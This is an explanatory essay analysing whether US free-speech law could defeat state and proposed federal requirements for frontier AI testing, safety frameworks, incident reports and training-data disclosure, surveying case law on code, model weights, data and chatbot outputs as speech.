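# Can free-speech law block mandatory testing and disclosure for frontier AI models?

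## What the laws require and how courts test them

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and courts apply it to laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The statutes identify these models by the computing power used to train them. Developers of these models must publish documents about how they handle catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Members of Congress have proposed going further by requiring testing and letting the federal government block a model's release. Some developers and their allies object that such requirements compel speech. If a court agrees, it can strike down a requirement even if the policy behind it is sensible.

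xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, is asking the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, to block AB 2013 on free-speech grounds. That California law requires developers to publicly describe their training data. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad free-speech ruling for the company could also affect the three state frontier AI laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. New York's law and the first duties under Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, so companies are preparing to comply before courts have settled whether these laws are constitutional.

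### Five kinds of duty

A free-speech claim applies to a particular duty, and one statute usually contains several. The enacted laws and the federal proposals impose five kinds of duties: testing a model, changing it, publishing documents about it, reporting to government, and obtaining approval before release.

None of the three state laws specifies a test that developers must run. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) can make testing mandatory indirectly. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If a company's framework says it will check whether its models can help someone build a biological weapon, that check becomes a legal obligation, and the state can sue if the company skips it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a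 Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes this design as trusting companies to devise their own risk practices while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims.

Federal proposals come closer to ordering tests outright. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a House bill that would require certain AI models to be tested before release. It also cites the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers security testing of frontier models. In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework that would also give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

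A duty to change a model might mean adding a safeguard, removing a capability or switching the system off. State law again works through the developer's framework, which has to describe the mitigations the company applies when its assessments find a danger. Federal proposals are more direct. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were debating a bill that would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products and give federal courts a role, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu's bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in an emergency, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

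Most current legal requirements are duties to publish information. AB 2013 has the broadest coverage. Its amended text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, applies to any developer of a generative AI system that Californians can use, paid or free, except for a few security, aviation and defence systems. The frontier laws require developers to publish the safety framework and, at each release, a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, which the industry usually calls a model card. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results.

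The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Dunne (2026), writing for a regulatory research centre at George Washington University, notes that no other American jurisdiction requires such an audit. The Great American AI Act draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An audit seems to involve both ordinary regulation, because the company must open its files to an inspector, and speech, because it must then publish the findings on its own website.

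Some required disclosures go to the government rather than the public. All three frontier laws require incident reports, which notify a state authority of events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also require large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its own models. The three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws. A federal version might let the commerce secretary request proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Senators were discussing this idea in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

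No enacted state frontier law makes a release depend on official approval. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest. It forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and Illinois has a similar clause. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The developer files it and pays a fee, but no state official has to find the model safe. The U.S. Senate draft would make release depend on official approval, because it includes a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, created only a voluntary government review before release.

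Several of these federal plans would also preempt state law. Stan reports that the Senate draft would override state AI laws, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act draft would do so for three years. Preemption would change which statutes courts review, but the First Amendment question would remain because the amendment binds both Congress and the states.

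The three enacted frontier statutes share most of their definitions. They define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's original act defined large developers by computing power, and that the legislature later changed the definition to align with California's. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). Illinois phases in its duties over two years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* reports that AB 2013 has no enforcement mechanism of its own.

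| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | In force | Incident report due | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI open to public use in California; no size threshold | Publish a summary of training data | January 1, 2026 | No such duty | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Publish framework and transparency reports; report incidents and internal-use risks | January 1, 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
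| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as SB 53 | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement on file | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | As New York, plus a yearly outside audit | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

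Smaller frontier developers must also provide a basic transparency report and incident reports, but the million-dollar penalty clauses in all three frontier laws name only large developers. In New York and Illinois, a missing disclosure statement carries an additional penalty of $1,000 a day.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three frontier laws, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a reasonable policy case, and many companies prefer disclosure to detailed technical commands. But disclosure rules, though lighter, can be harder to defend in court because they require developers to write, publish and explain, and the First Amendment protects speech. A rule requiring a particular safeguard would mostly regulate what developers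 do.

### Why a company can object to being made to speak

The First Amendment mentions only Congress, but since *Gitlow v. New York* in 1925 the Supreme Court has applied its speech guarantee to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. The guarantee covers every branch of government, from a legislature to a city council. It does not bind private parties, so a developer has no First Amendment claim against a cloud provider that refuses to host a model until it receives test results. A developer also has no claim over a truly voluntary agreement with government. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a federal standards agency access to major new models before and after release; a company that has agreed to such access has not been compelled. That changes if officials extract the agreement with threats. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024)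 the Supreme Court held that a regulator may not use her power over private companies to coerce them into punishing someone else's speech. A civil penalty of $1 million is clearly compulsion, and defenders of the state laws can concede that.

In explaining why companies have free-speech rights, the Supreme Court starts with the speech and its audience. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), it struck down a Massachusetts law that barred banks and other businesses from spending money to influence most ballot questions. The Court reasoned that the value of speech to the public does not depend on whether it comes from a person or a corporation. Two years earlier, in a case about a Virginia rule against advertising prescription drug prices, the Court had extended protection to commercial speech, which at its core is speech that proposes a sale. Much of its argument there was that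 buyers need price information to make choices.

This emphasis on buyers gives an AI developer a right to advertise its model, but it also weakens the developer's objection when the state requires it to tell buyers something true. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Court described an advertiser's constitutional interest in withholding factual information from its advertising as minimal.

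Compelled speech is speech that the government requires a person or company to make. In the leading case, *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that public schools could not force children to salute the flag. The Court addressed compelled statements of fact in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what share of their recent collections had gone to charity. The state argued that this was only factual information, but the Court held that compelled statements of fact also burden speech, because making a speaker say what he would otherwise leave out changes the content of what he says. A fundraiser who has to open with an unflattering percentage is giving a different pitch, and may lose the donor before he can make his case.

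*Riley* also matters for AI law because the Court suggested that North Carolina could publish the fundraisers' financial filings itself. The Court did not treat the state's need for information as a reason to make fundraisers state it themselves.

Taken literally, a right not to be forced to state facts would threaten the laws that require tax returns, securities filings and nutrition labels, and no court has gone that far. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) states the accepted position that a law requiring a business to tell the public about what it sells regulates speech, so a court has to review it under the First Amendment. The law may survive that review, and its chances depend heavily on which test the court uses.

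### The four tests

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a law to pass. It is the default for content-based laws, which apply to speech because of its subject or message, and a law that prescribes what someone must say usually counts as content-based. The government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which generally means that no less restrictive measure would work as well. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town allowed political signs to stay up for months but made a small church remove signs directing people to its services within an hour after each service. The town defended its rules on grounds of traffic safety and appearance. The Court held that the rules were content-based and failed strict scrutiny, since the directional signs were no uglier or more distracting than political ones. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that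 laws rarely survive this test.

Courts apply the *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, to commercial speech. A court first checks that the speech concerns something lawful and is not misleading, because false advertising gets no protection. The government must then show that it has a substantial interest, that the law directly advances that interest, and that the restriction is no more extensive than necessary. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), the Court explained that this last element requires a reasonable fit between means and end, not the least restrictive means available. In *Central Hudson* itself (1980), New York had tried to save energy by banning utilities from promoting the use of electricity. The Court accepted the goal and agreed that the ban advanced it, but struck the ban down because it also covered advertisements for equipment that would have reduced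 energy use.

*Zauderer* review is the lenient test for required commercial disclosures. The disclosure must be purely factual and uncontroversial, must be reasonably related to a legitimate state interest, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Philip Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. Few non-lawyers would realize that they could still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that. An appeals court later applied the test to country-of-origin labels on meat. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that most disclosure laws survive this test. Judges disagree about when to apply it: some confine it to correcting misleading advertisements, while others use it for factual disclosures that serve health, safety or other public interests.

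The *O'Brien* test is the form of intermediate scrutiny for laws that are aimed at conduct but incidentally burden expression. It comes from a 1968 case in which the Supreme Court upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. To pass the test, a law must fall within the government's constitutional power and further an important or substantial interest. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression, and the incidental burden on speech must be no greater than the interest requires. Later cases soften the last requirement, so a law need not be the least restrictive option, but it may not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

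Under the *O'Brien* test, a city that bans outdoor fires may enforce the ban against a protester who burns a flag in a park, because the rule is about fire and applies equally to someone burning leaves. If the city instead forbids burning flags as an insult to the nation, it is targeting the message, so *O'Brien* no longer applies and a court will almost certainly strike down the law. This distinction matters for AI law whenever a state requires a safeguard for physical safety and the developer argues that its model's design is a form of expression.

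Many other regulations never face any of these tests. A newspaper has to obey the fire code and pay payroll taxes, and courts review such rules only for a rational basis, a standard the government almost always meets. A state defending a testing duty will try to have it reviewed under that standard.

### The order in which a court decides

Suppose a law requires developers, before releasing a frontier model, to test whether it gives expert help with biological weapons and to publish the results. A judge would first ask whether each requirement regulates speech. Publishing the results is plainly speech. Running the test looks more like conduct, similar to crash-testing a car, although a developer could argue that the questions put to a language model and its answers are themselves expression. If the judge finds that testing involves no protected speech and does not meaningfully burden expression,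 the testing requirement is safe from a First Amendment challenge.

For the half of the law that does regulate speech, the judge considers what kind of speech it is. The test results might help customers choose between products, which would suggest commercial speech. Or they might amount to an opinion on a contested scientific question, how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe, with little connection to any sale. The audience also matters, because requiring a confidential filing with an agency burdens the company's speech less than requiring a statement on its own website. If the law also barred release until an official had approved the results, the developer would argue that it was a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before anyone hears it. Courts are especially suspicious of such rules.

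The answers determine the test, and the test can determine the result on identical facts. If a confidential report to a health agency would protect the public almost as well as publication, a court applying strict scrutiny could strike down a law requiring publication because the state had a less restrictive way to reach its goal. Under *Central Hudson*, the state could still win by showing that publication is a reasonable fit, perhaps because outside scientists can check published results. Under *Zauderer*, the alternative would matter little so long as the disclosure was factual, uncontroversial and not burdensome. This is why lawyers on both sides of the AI cases argue so much over which test applies. In the xAI suit, Judge Jesus Bernal chose *Central Hudson*, and that choice is now in dispute on appeal.

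The judge only then considers whether the government has met its burden, which depends on evidence of how serious the danger is, whether the law reduces it, and how much speech the law affects. The judge can reach different answers for different parts of the statute. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both contain severability clauses, under which courts are to leave the rest of the law in force if they invalidate one provision. Under such a clause, the imaginary developer could win the right not to publish its results and still have to run the test.

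## Whether code, model weights, data and outputs are speech

Publishing a report is speech whatever its subject, but a duty to test or change a model regulates speech only if some part of the model, or of what people do with it, counts as speech. Developers can make that claim about the code that trains and runs the model, the model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its outputs), the training data, and the text or images the model produces. Appeals courts have been ruling on code since the 1990s. There is one main Supreme Court case on data, and the two sides read it differently. The debate over weights and outputs is still mostly among scholars.

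### Code

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper and in two programs written in C, a common programming language, and later wrote the programs out as instructions in English. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish, officials told him that Snuffle was a munition and that the paper, the programs and the instructions all required a licence. The Commerce Department later took over the licensing. Its rules exempted encryption code printed on paper but covered the same code on a floppy disk or a public website.

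Bernstein won two to one in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). The decision depended largely on the difference between source code and object code. Programmers write source code in a language that other programmers can read. A program called a compiler then translates it into object code, which a computer can run but people can rarely follow. Bernstein submitted statements from cryptographers explaining that they used source code to express ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. On that evidence, Judge Betty Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, so the First Amendment protects it. She held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

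The government had argued that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it. Fletcher answered that, by this reasoning, any trace of function would remove the protection for expression. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this could not give the government unlimited power to regulate speech. But she also stressed that the ruling was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and the majority took no position on object code.

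The ruling lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999), but they never ruled. Accounts differ on why. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reports that the government settled and let Bernstein post his work. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, say that the government changed its encryption rules, which left the judges nothing to decide. Either way, the opinion binds no court. Technology companies and their lawyers still cite it for the slogan that code is speech, which Rozenshtein considers a misreading. He reads *Bernstein* as establishing only that being code does not stop something from being speech. Whether a particular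 law regulates the code's expression or its function is a separate question.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further than Fletcher. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, just as musicians communicate through scores that most people cannot read. It did not examine how people used the code, and the Third Circuit later criticized that omission in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The Sixth Circuit did consider the code's function when choosing the level of scrutiny, and it sent the case back for review under intermediate scrutiny.

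*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows why establishing that code is speech may not help a challenger much. Film studios sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, under a federal copyright law that bans trafficking in tools for unlocking encrypted DVDs. He had posted the source and object code for one such program. The Second Circuit accepted that both kinds of code are speech when one programmer passes them to another, because a trained reader can learn from them how the DVD lock works. But anyone can also run the program to open the lock without reading the code. The court concluded that the law applied to the program only because of what it could do, and that this capability was not speech. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban.

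The court also said that a programmer's instructions to a computer never count as speech. What a program conveys to its user may count, depending on whether the information engages the user's mind, but a program's function does not become speech because the user clicks to run it. This part of *Corley* matters more for language models than it did for DVDs, because a model's outputs can go either to a person or to another machine.

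Later courts have mostly followed *Corley*. Atkinson and colleagues describe a 2022 case, *Green v. Department of Justice*, in which the government conceded that code written for people to read is expressive. The government still won because the D.C. Circuit found that the copyright law, the same one at issue in *Corley*, was aimed at the code's function.

The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, has now made it harder for challengers to reach First Amendment scrutiny. New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state, other than a registered or licensed gun manufacturer, files that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, argued that all code is speech. In February 2026 Judge Cheryl Krause agreed that code can be speech but held that courts may not assume it. She rejected the comparison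 with musical scores because every use of a score is expressive, while a program can carry out a task without conveying an idea to anyone. She also used an example from the law professor Orin Kerr to show that code is not speech just because it can inform people. Robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a free-speech right to do it.

Under Third Circuit law, a judge now has to consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it conveys, if anything. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not supply those facts. The complaint listed file formats without explaining what each one did or which ones the statute covered, and Defense Distributed turned down a chance to add detail. So the court never decided whether gun-printing files are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss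 Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as partly good news for technology companies, because it confirmed that code can qualify for protection.

In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree, and asks whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates or only code with further signs of expressiveness. New Jersey at first declined to respond. According to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Court then requested a response, and the state filed its opposition on November 25, 2026. As of early December the Court had not said whether it would hear the case. The Third Circuit's approach does differ from *Junger* on what a challenger has to show at the start. The difference may matter less to the outcome, because courts that treat code as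 speech have still applied only intermediate scrutiny to laws aimed at the code's function, and a state can often pass that test.

### Model weights

A frontier model's weights are billions of numbers, often hundreds of billions, which an automated process adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. A law restricts weights directly if it bars a developer from publishing them or controls their export.

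Rozenshtein and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, set out the case against protection in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They were writing about SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024. The bill would have required frontier developers either to certify that a model lacked certain catastrophic abilities or to add precautions against the use of those abilities. This would have prevented some open releases, because a developer loses control of a model once anyone can download it.

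The three professors argue that no human writes weights and no human can read them. They point out that leading experts needed months, and a lot of computing power, to begin to interpret one medium-sized model. The Supreme Court treats conduct as expressive when someone intends to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. The professors argue that raw weights meet neither condition. In his own article, Rozenshtein illustrates this by printing a few lines of Python code next to the weights of a toy model. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can learn nothing from the list of numbers without running it or analysing it by computer. He also considers whether weights might deserve protection as scientific data, since the raw output of a seismograph is no more informative to a reader. He answers that people mainly use weights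 to make a computer do something. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) agree in *Securing the Weights* and classify the release of weights as conduct.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, the lawyer Michel Paradis (2024) replies that this debate wrongly treats weights as code. Computer scientists distinguish the instructions a computer carries out from the data it works on, and he puts weights with the data. He accepts only intermediate scrutiny for algorithms, because they mostly express how to do something. But he argues that a language model's weights encode a carefully selected body of human writing. He points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would behave very differently from one trained on MSNBC. He doesn't think it matters that the encoding is unreadable, since the same is true of the etchings on a CD and the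 pulses in a fibre-optic cable. His claim covers only language models, not systems that play Go or predict how proteins fold.

Paradis is right that unreadability alone does not decide whether weights are speech. Nobody can read a DVD by looking at it, yet the government could not ban a film by banning the disc. But a DVD plays a film that somebody made, whereas a language model needs a prompt and usually produces text that nobody wrote beforehand. Paradis accepts that weights do not convey discrete ideas as a sentence does, but replies that the Constitution also protects music, which has no literal meaning. However, audiences listen to the music itself, while people who download weights nearly always want to run them. Under the Third Circuit's approach, that use would count heavily against treating weights as speech.

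Model weights could count as speech in some cases. If a laboratory publishes the weights of a small model so that other scientists can study how it represents grammar, those scientists could testify about what they learn from the file, which is the sort of evidence Bernstein offered. Companies that keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet have a weaker claim that the weights communicate anything, since nobody outside receives them. Better tools for interpreting models would strengthen the laboratory's case more than the companies'.

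Developers make many choices that shape a model's weights, which weakens the argument that weights are not speech because no human writes them. Here Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large social media companies could remove or rank users' posts. The Supreme Court explained that compiling and arranging other people's speech is itself expression, even when a company uses algorithms to apply its standards. *AI + 1A*, Corbin Barthold's 2026 paper for the think tank TechFreedom, acknowledges that this explanation was not strictly necessary to the ruling. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had mishandled the facial challenges. It also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of their own.

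*Moody* fits a newsfeed better than model weights. A social media user sees the posts the company selected, in the order it chose, while a chatbot user never sees the training documents, only text the model generates after learning from them. The analogy between selecting training data and curating a feed would be strong if a state required developers to train on equal amounts of liberal and conservative writing, because the state would be overriding the developer's selection. It is much weaker against a law that applies because training passed a computing threshold or because the model can help make a weapon, since neither fact depends on which views the developer chose to include.

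Even if a court accepted that weights are pure speech, it would not automatically apply strict scrutiny. Paradis compares limits on a model's size with rules about the tone of a piece of music, which he says would have to survive strict scrutiny. But in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to New York City's control of the sound system at a Central Park bandshell and upheld it, because the city was concerned with noise rather than what the bands had to say. A threshold based only on computing power also does not depend on content.

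*Corley* is harder for the state to use when the danger comes from information a model gives people. In *Corley*, the harm occurred when a machine decrypted a film. An AI agent that breaks into a computer network causes harm in a similar way, so a law aimed at that ability resembles the copyright law in *Corley*. But if a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus, the harm comes only after a person has read and understood the explanation. A state that restricts weights for that reason is worried about information reaching a reader, so calling the weights functional does not fully answer the free-speech objection. The state would also have to defend restricting the outputs.

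### Training data

Developers who claim protection for data usually start with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Data companies were buying pharmacies' records of which doctors prescribed which drugs. They sold reports based on these records to drug manufacturers, whose sales representatives used the reports to tailor pitches to individual doctors. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing without the doctor's consent, and barred manufacturers from using them that way, but allowed other uses such as research. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3.

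Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that creating and sharing information is speech, and that there was a strong argument for treating the prescription records as speech too. He said the Court did not need to decide that question because, even if the records were a mere commodity, Vermont had denied them to people whose message it disliked while letting others have them. He compared this to a law forbidding trade magazines to buy or use ink. Although ink is not speech, such a law would plainly be an attempt to affect what the magazines publish.

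The Third Circuit had to decide how much this helped Defense Distributed, which argued that its files were information and therefore speech. Krause treated Kennedy's sentence about information in *Sorrell* as dictum, a remark unnecessary to the Court's result, and held that Vermont lost because it had discriminated against a viewpoint. She thought cases about navigational charts were a closer comparison, since courts have treated the charts as products even though they are full of information. In a 1991 case, the Ninth Circuit likened an aeronautical chart to a compass and contrasted it with a book about mushrooms, which it considered pure thought and expression.

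The law professor Jane Bambauer takes a much broader view in "Is Data Speech?" (*Stanford Law Review*, 2014). She argues that the First Amendment protects creating knowledge as well as communicating it, so recording facts can deserve protection before anyone has said anything about them. When it is unclear whether an activity counts as speech, she says courts should look at the government's motive. If the state restricts data because it fears what people will learn from it, a court should apply First Amendment scrutiny. She was writing about privacy laws, and concluded that data is speech in every context relevant to them.

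These authorities lead to different results for different AI laws. A state that barred developers from training on articles critical of the police would have trouble under *Sorrell* even if training data were as inexpressive as ink. A ban on training with detailed data about pathogens is a harder case. Bambauer's approach would subject it to First Amendment scrutiny, because the state's whole purpose is to keep certain knowledge from spreading. A court following *Corley* and the Third Circuit could answer that feeding files to a training program is communication with a machine. That doesn't seem to resolve Bambauer's point, since people train models in order to use what the models have learned. Copyright and trade-secret law would still apply either way, as Paradis accepts.

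AB 2013 does not raise this problem, because it leaves developers free to train on any data the law otherwise allows. The speech it regulates is the description that developers publish.

### Outputs

In "AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech" (*Washington University Law Review*, 2024), Salib argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a chatbot produces text. The system has no constitutional rights. The user only asked a question, and people don't attribute an answer to the person who asked. The developer built the system to produce almost any statement, including many it has never thought of or would reject. Salib compares the developer to a parent, whose child's remarks are not the parent's own expression. The Lawfare article gives the example of ChatGPT describing the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing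 about.

Defenders of protection often start with the audience's rights. Barthold relies on a line of Supreme Court cases recognizing a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it held that a city could not make a bookseller strictly liable for obscene books, because he would then stock fewer books and his customers would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold concludes that a state cannot avoid the reader's rights by regulating the chatbot company instead. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, also argues that the First Amendment protects people who use AI to find information and express themselves. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect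 Generative AI Outputs?*, adds that courts protect video games even though the player's actions help determine what appears on the screen. He says protection depends on whether the result communicates.

Atkinson and colleagues reject the listener's argument as circular. They argue that a model has no intention to communicate, so its output is not speech, and there is no right to receive speech that does not exist. The Supreme Court cases do not settle this. The publishers of the propaganda in *Lamont* were abroad, but they were still people with something to say. Barthold acknowledges that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the counterpart of someone else's right to speak, but he cites other passages that treat access to information as valuable in itself.

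He also argues from the developer's rights. Companies choose training data, set objectives and decide what their chatbots should refuse to discuss, and he regards these as editorial decisions like the ones in *Moody*. His best example is from 2024, when Google's Gemini produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google, and Google changed the system. The argument is persuasive for deliberate policies, such as an instruction to avoid partisan endorsements, because they reflect a human choice about what to convey. It is less persuasive for an answer on rootworms that nobody at the company considered. Atkinson and colleagues allow for a similar distinction when they say that protection becomes more likely as a developer directs a model towards a particular output.

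Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised the same difficulty in her separate opinion in *Moody*, asking whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Barthold complains that judges, including a Ninth Circuit panel in 2025, have treated her questions as though she had answered them. He compares an AI company to Jackson Pollock, who did not know where every drop of paint would land.

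In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida considered whether a language model's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, after her teenage son died by suicide. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She refused, writing that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. But as Lyons emphasizes, she said only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. She also allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights, and let product-liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

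*Garcia* shows that a judge may demand a proper argument for treating AI text as speech and, until one is made, may separate a product's design from its content. The case settled before the judge or an appeals court could go further, so it did not establish that chatbot outputs lack protection. As an early trial court ruling, it also binds no other judge.

The scholars disagree less about practical results than the titles of their articles suggest. The three Lawfare authors agree that a court should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government. They would generally treat AI as a tool for expression, which gets some protection, and apply intermediate scrutiny to safety laws. Barthold would apply strict scrutiny to any law that singles out particular content. A rule requiring models to withhold instructions for making biological weapons could probably survive intermediate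 scrutiny but would face a serious challenge under strict scrutiny.

Even full protection would not cover every dangerous answer. The Lawfare article notes that the Supreme Court permits restrictions on speech that is integral to crime or materially assists foreign terrorists, and argues that the most hazardous outputs would almost certainly fall into one of those categories. That may be too confident about a general explanation given to someone with no criminal purpose. Lyons points out that courts have protected recipes and instruction manuals. The comparison with navigational charts could help a state if it can show that users follow a model's technical instructions step by step and rely on them as they would on an instrument.

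The state's position is stronger when nobody reads the output. Models increasingly act as agents that send commands to other software. An agent's command to delete a database is an instruction to a machine, which would not be speech under *Corley*, even if the same model also writes poems. A law limited to such actions could avoid most of the argument about chatbots that a law covering all "outputs" would face.

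### Which duties depend on the answers

Even if courts decide all of these disputes against the developers, a company would still have a First Amendment objection to being required to write and publish a safety framework, because the framework is a statement by the company. A chemical plant's operator would have the same objection to a similar requirement. Model cards, incident reports, public audit summaries and AB 2013's descriptions of training data raise the same speech question. Atkinson and colleagues, who deny that model outputs are speech, still warn that courts might treat mandatory transparency reports as compelled speech, though they add that such reports do not fit neatly with the classic cases, in which the government forced someone to carry a particular message.

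Whether a model is speech matters much more for duties that act on the model directly. A ban on publishing weights or sending them abroad would depend heavily on the dispute between Rozenshtein and Paradis. A rule against training on certain material would raise the questions in *Sorrell*. A duty to block particular answers, or an order to withdraw a chatbot because of what it tells people, would depend mainly on whether outputs are speech. If the order instead rested on a model's ability to attack computer networks by itself, the state could rely on *Corley*. Duties to protect weights from theft should raise little difficulty under any of these theories, and even Barthold accepts that states can regulate an AI company's cybersecurity.

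A ruling that weights or outputs are not speech would therefore do little to protect a publication duty in the same statute, because a company can challenge that duty without proving that either is speech. xAI, for example, can object to having to describe its training data without persuading the Ninth Circuit that the data, or anything its chatbot produces, is speech.

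## Duties to test a model and to change it

A testing law can impose up to three duties on a developer: to run a test, to let an outside evaluator run one, and to change the model because of the result. Legislators often put all three in one clause, but the free-speech objection is much stronger against some than against others. A company will struggle to show that the state has interfered with its speech if it only has to run an experiment in its own laboratory, but it has a better argument if it has to retrain its chatbot to answer differently.

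### Running a test

To test a language model, staff typically give it questions or tasks, record what it does and score the results. A state would call this conduct rather than speech, because the law requires the company to run an experiment but leaves it free to say whatever it likes about the model. Carmakers have to meet crash standards and drug companies have to run trials, and those duties don't become speech regulation just because engineers keep records.

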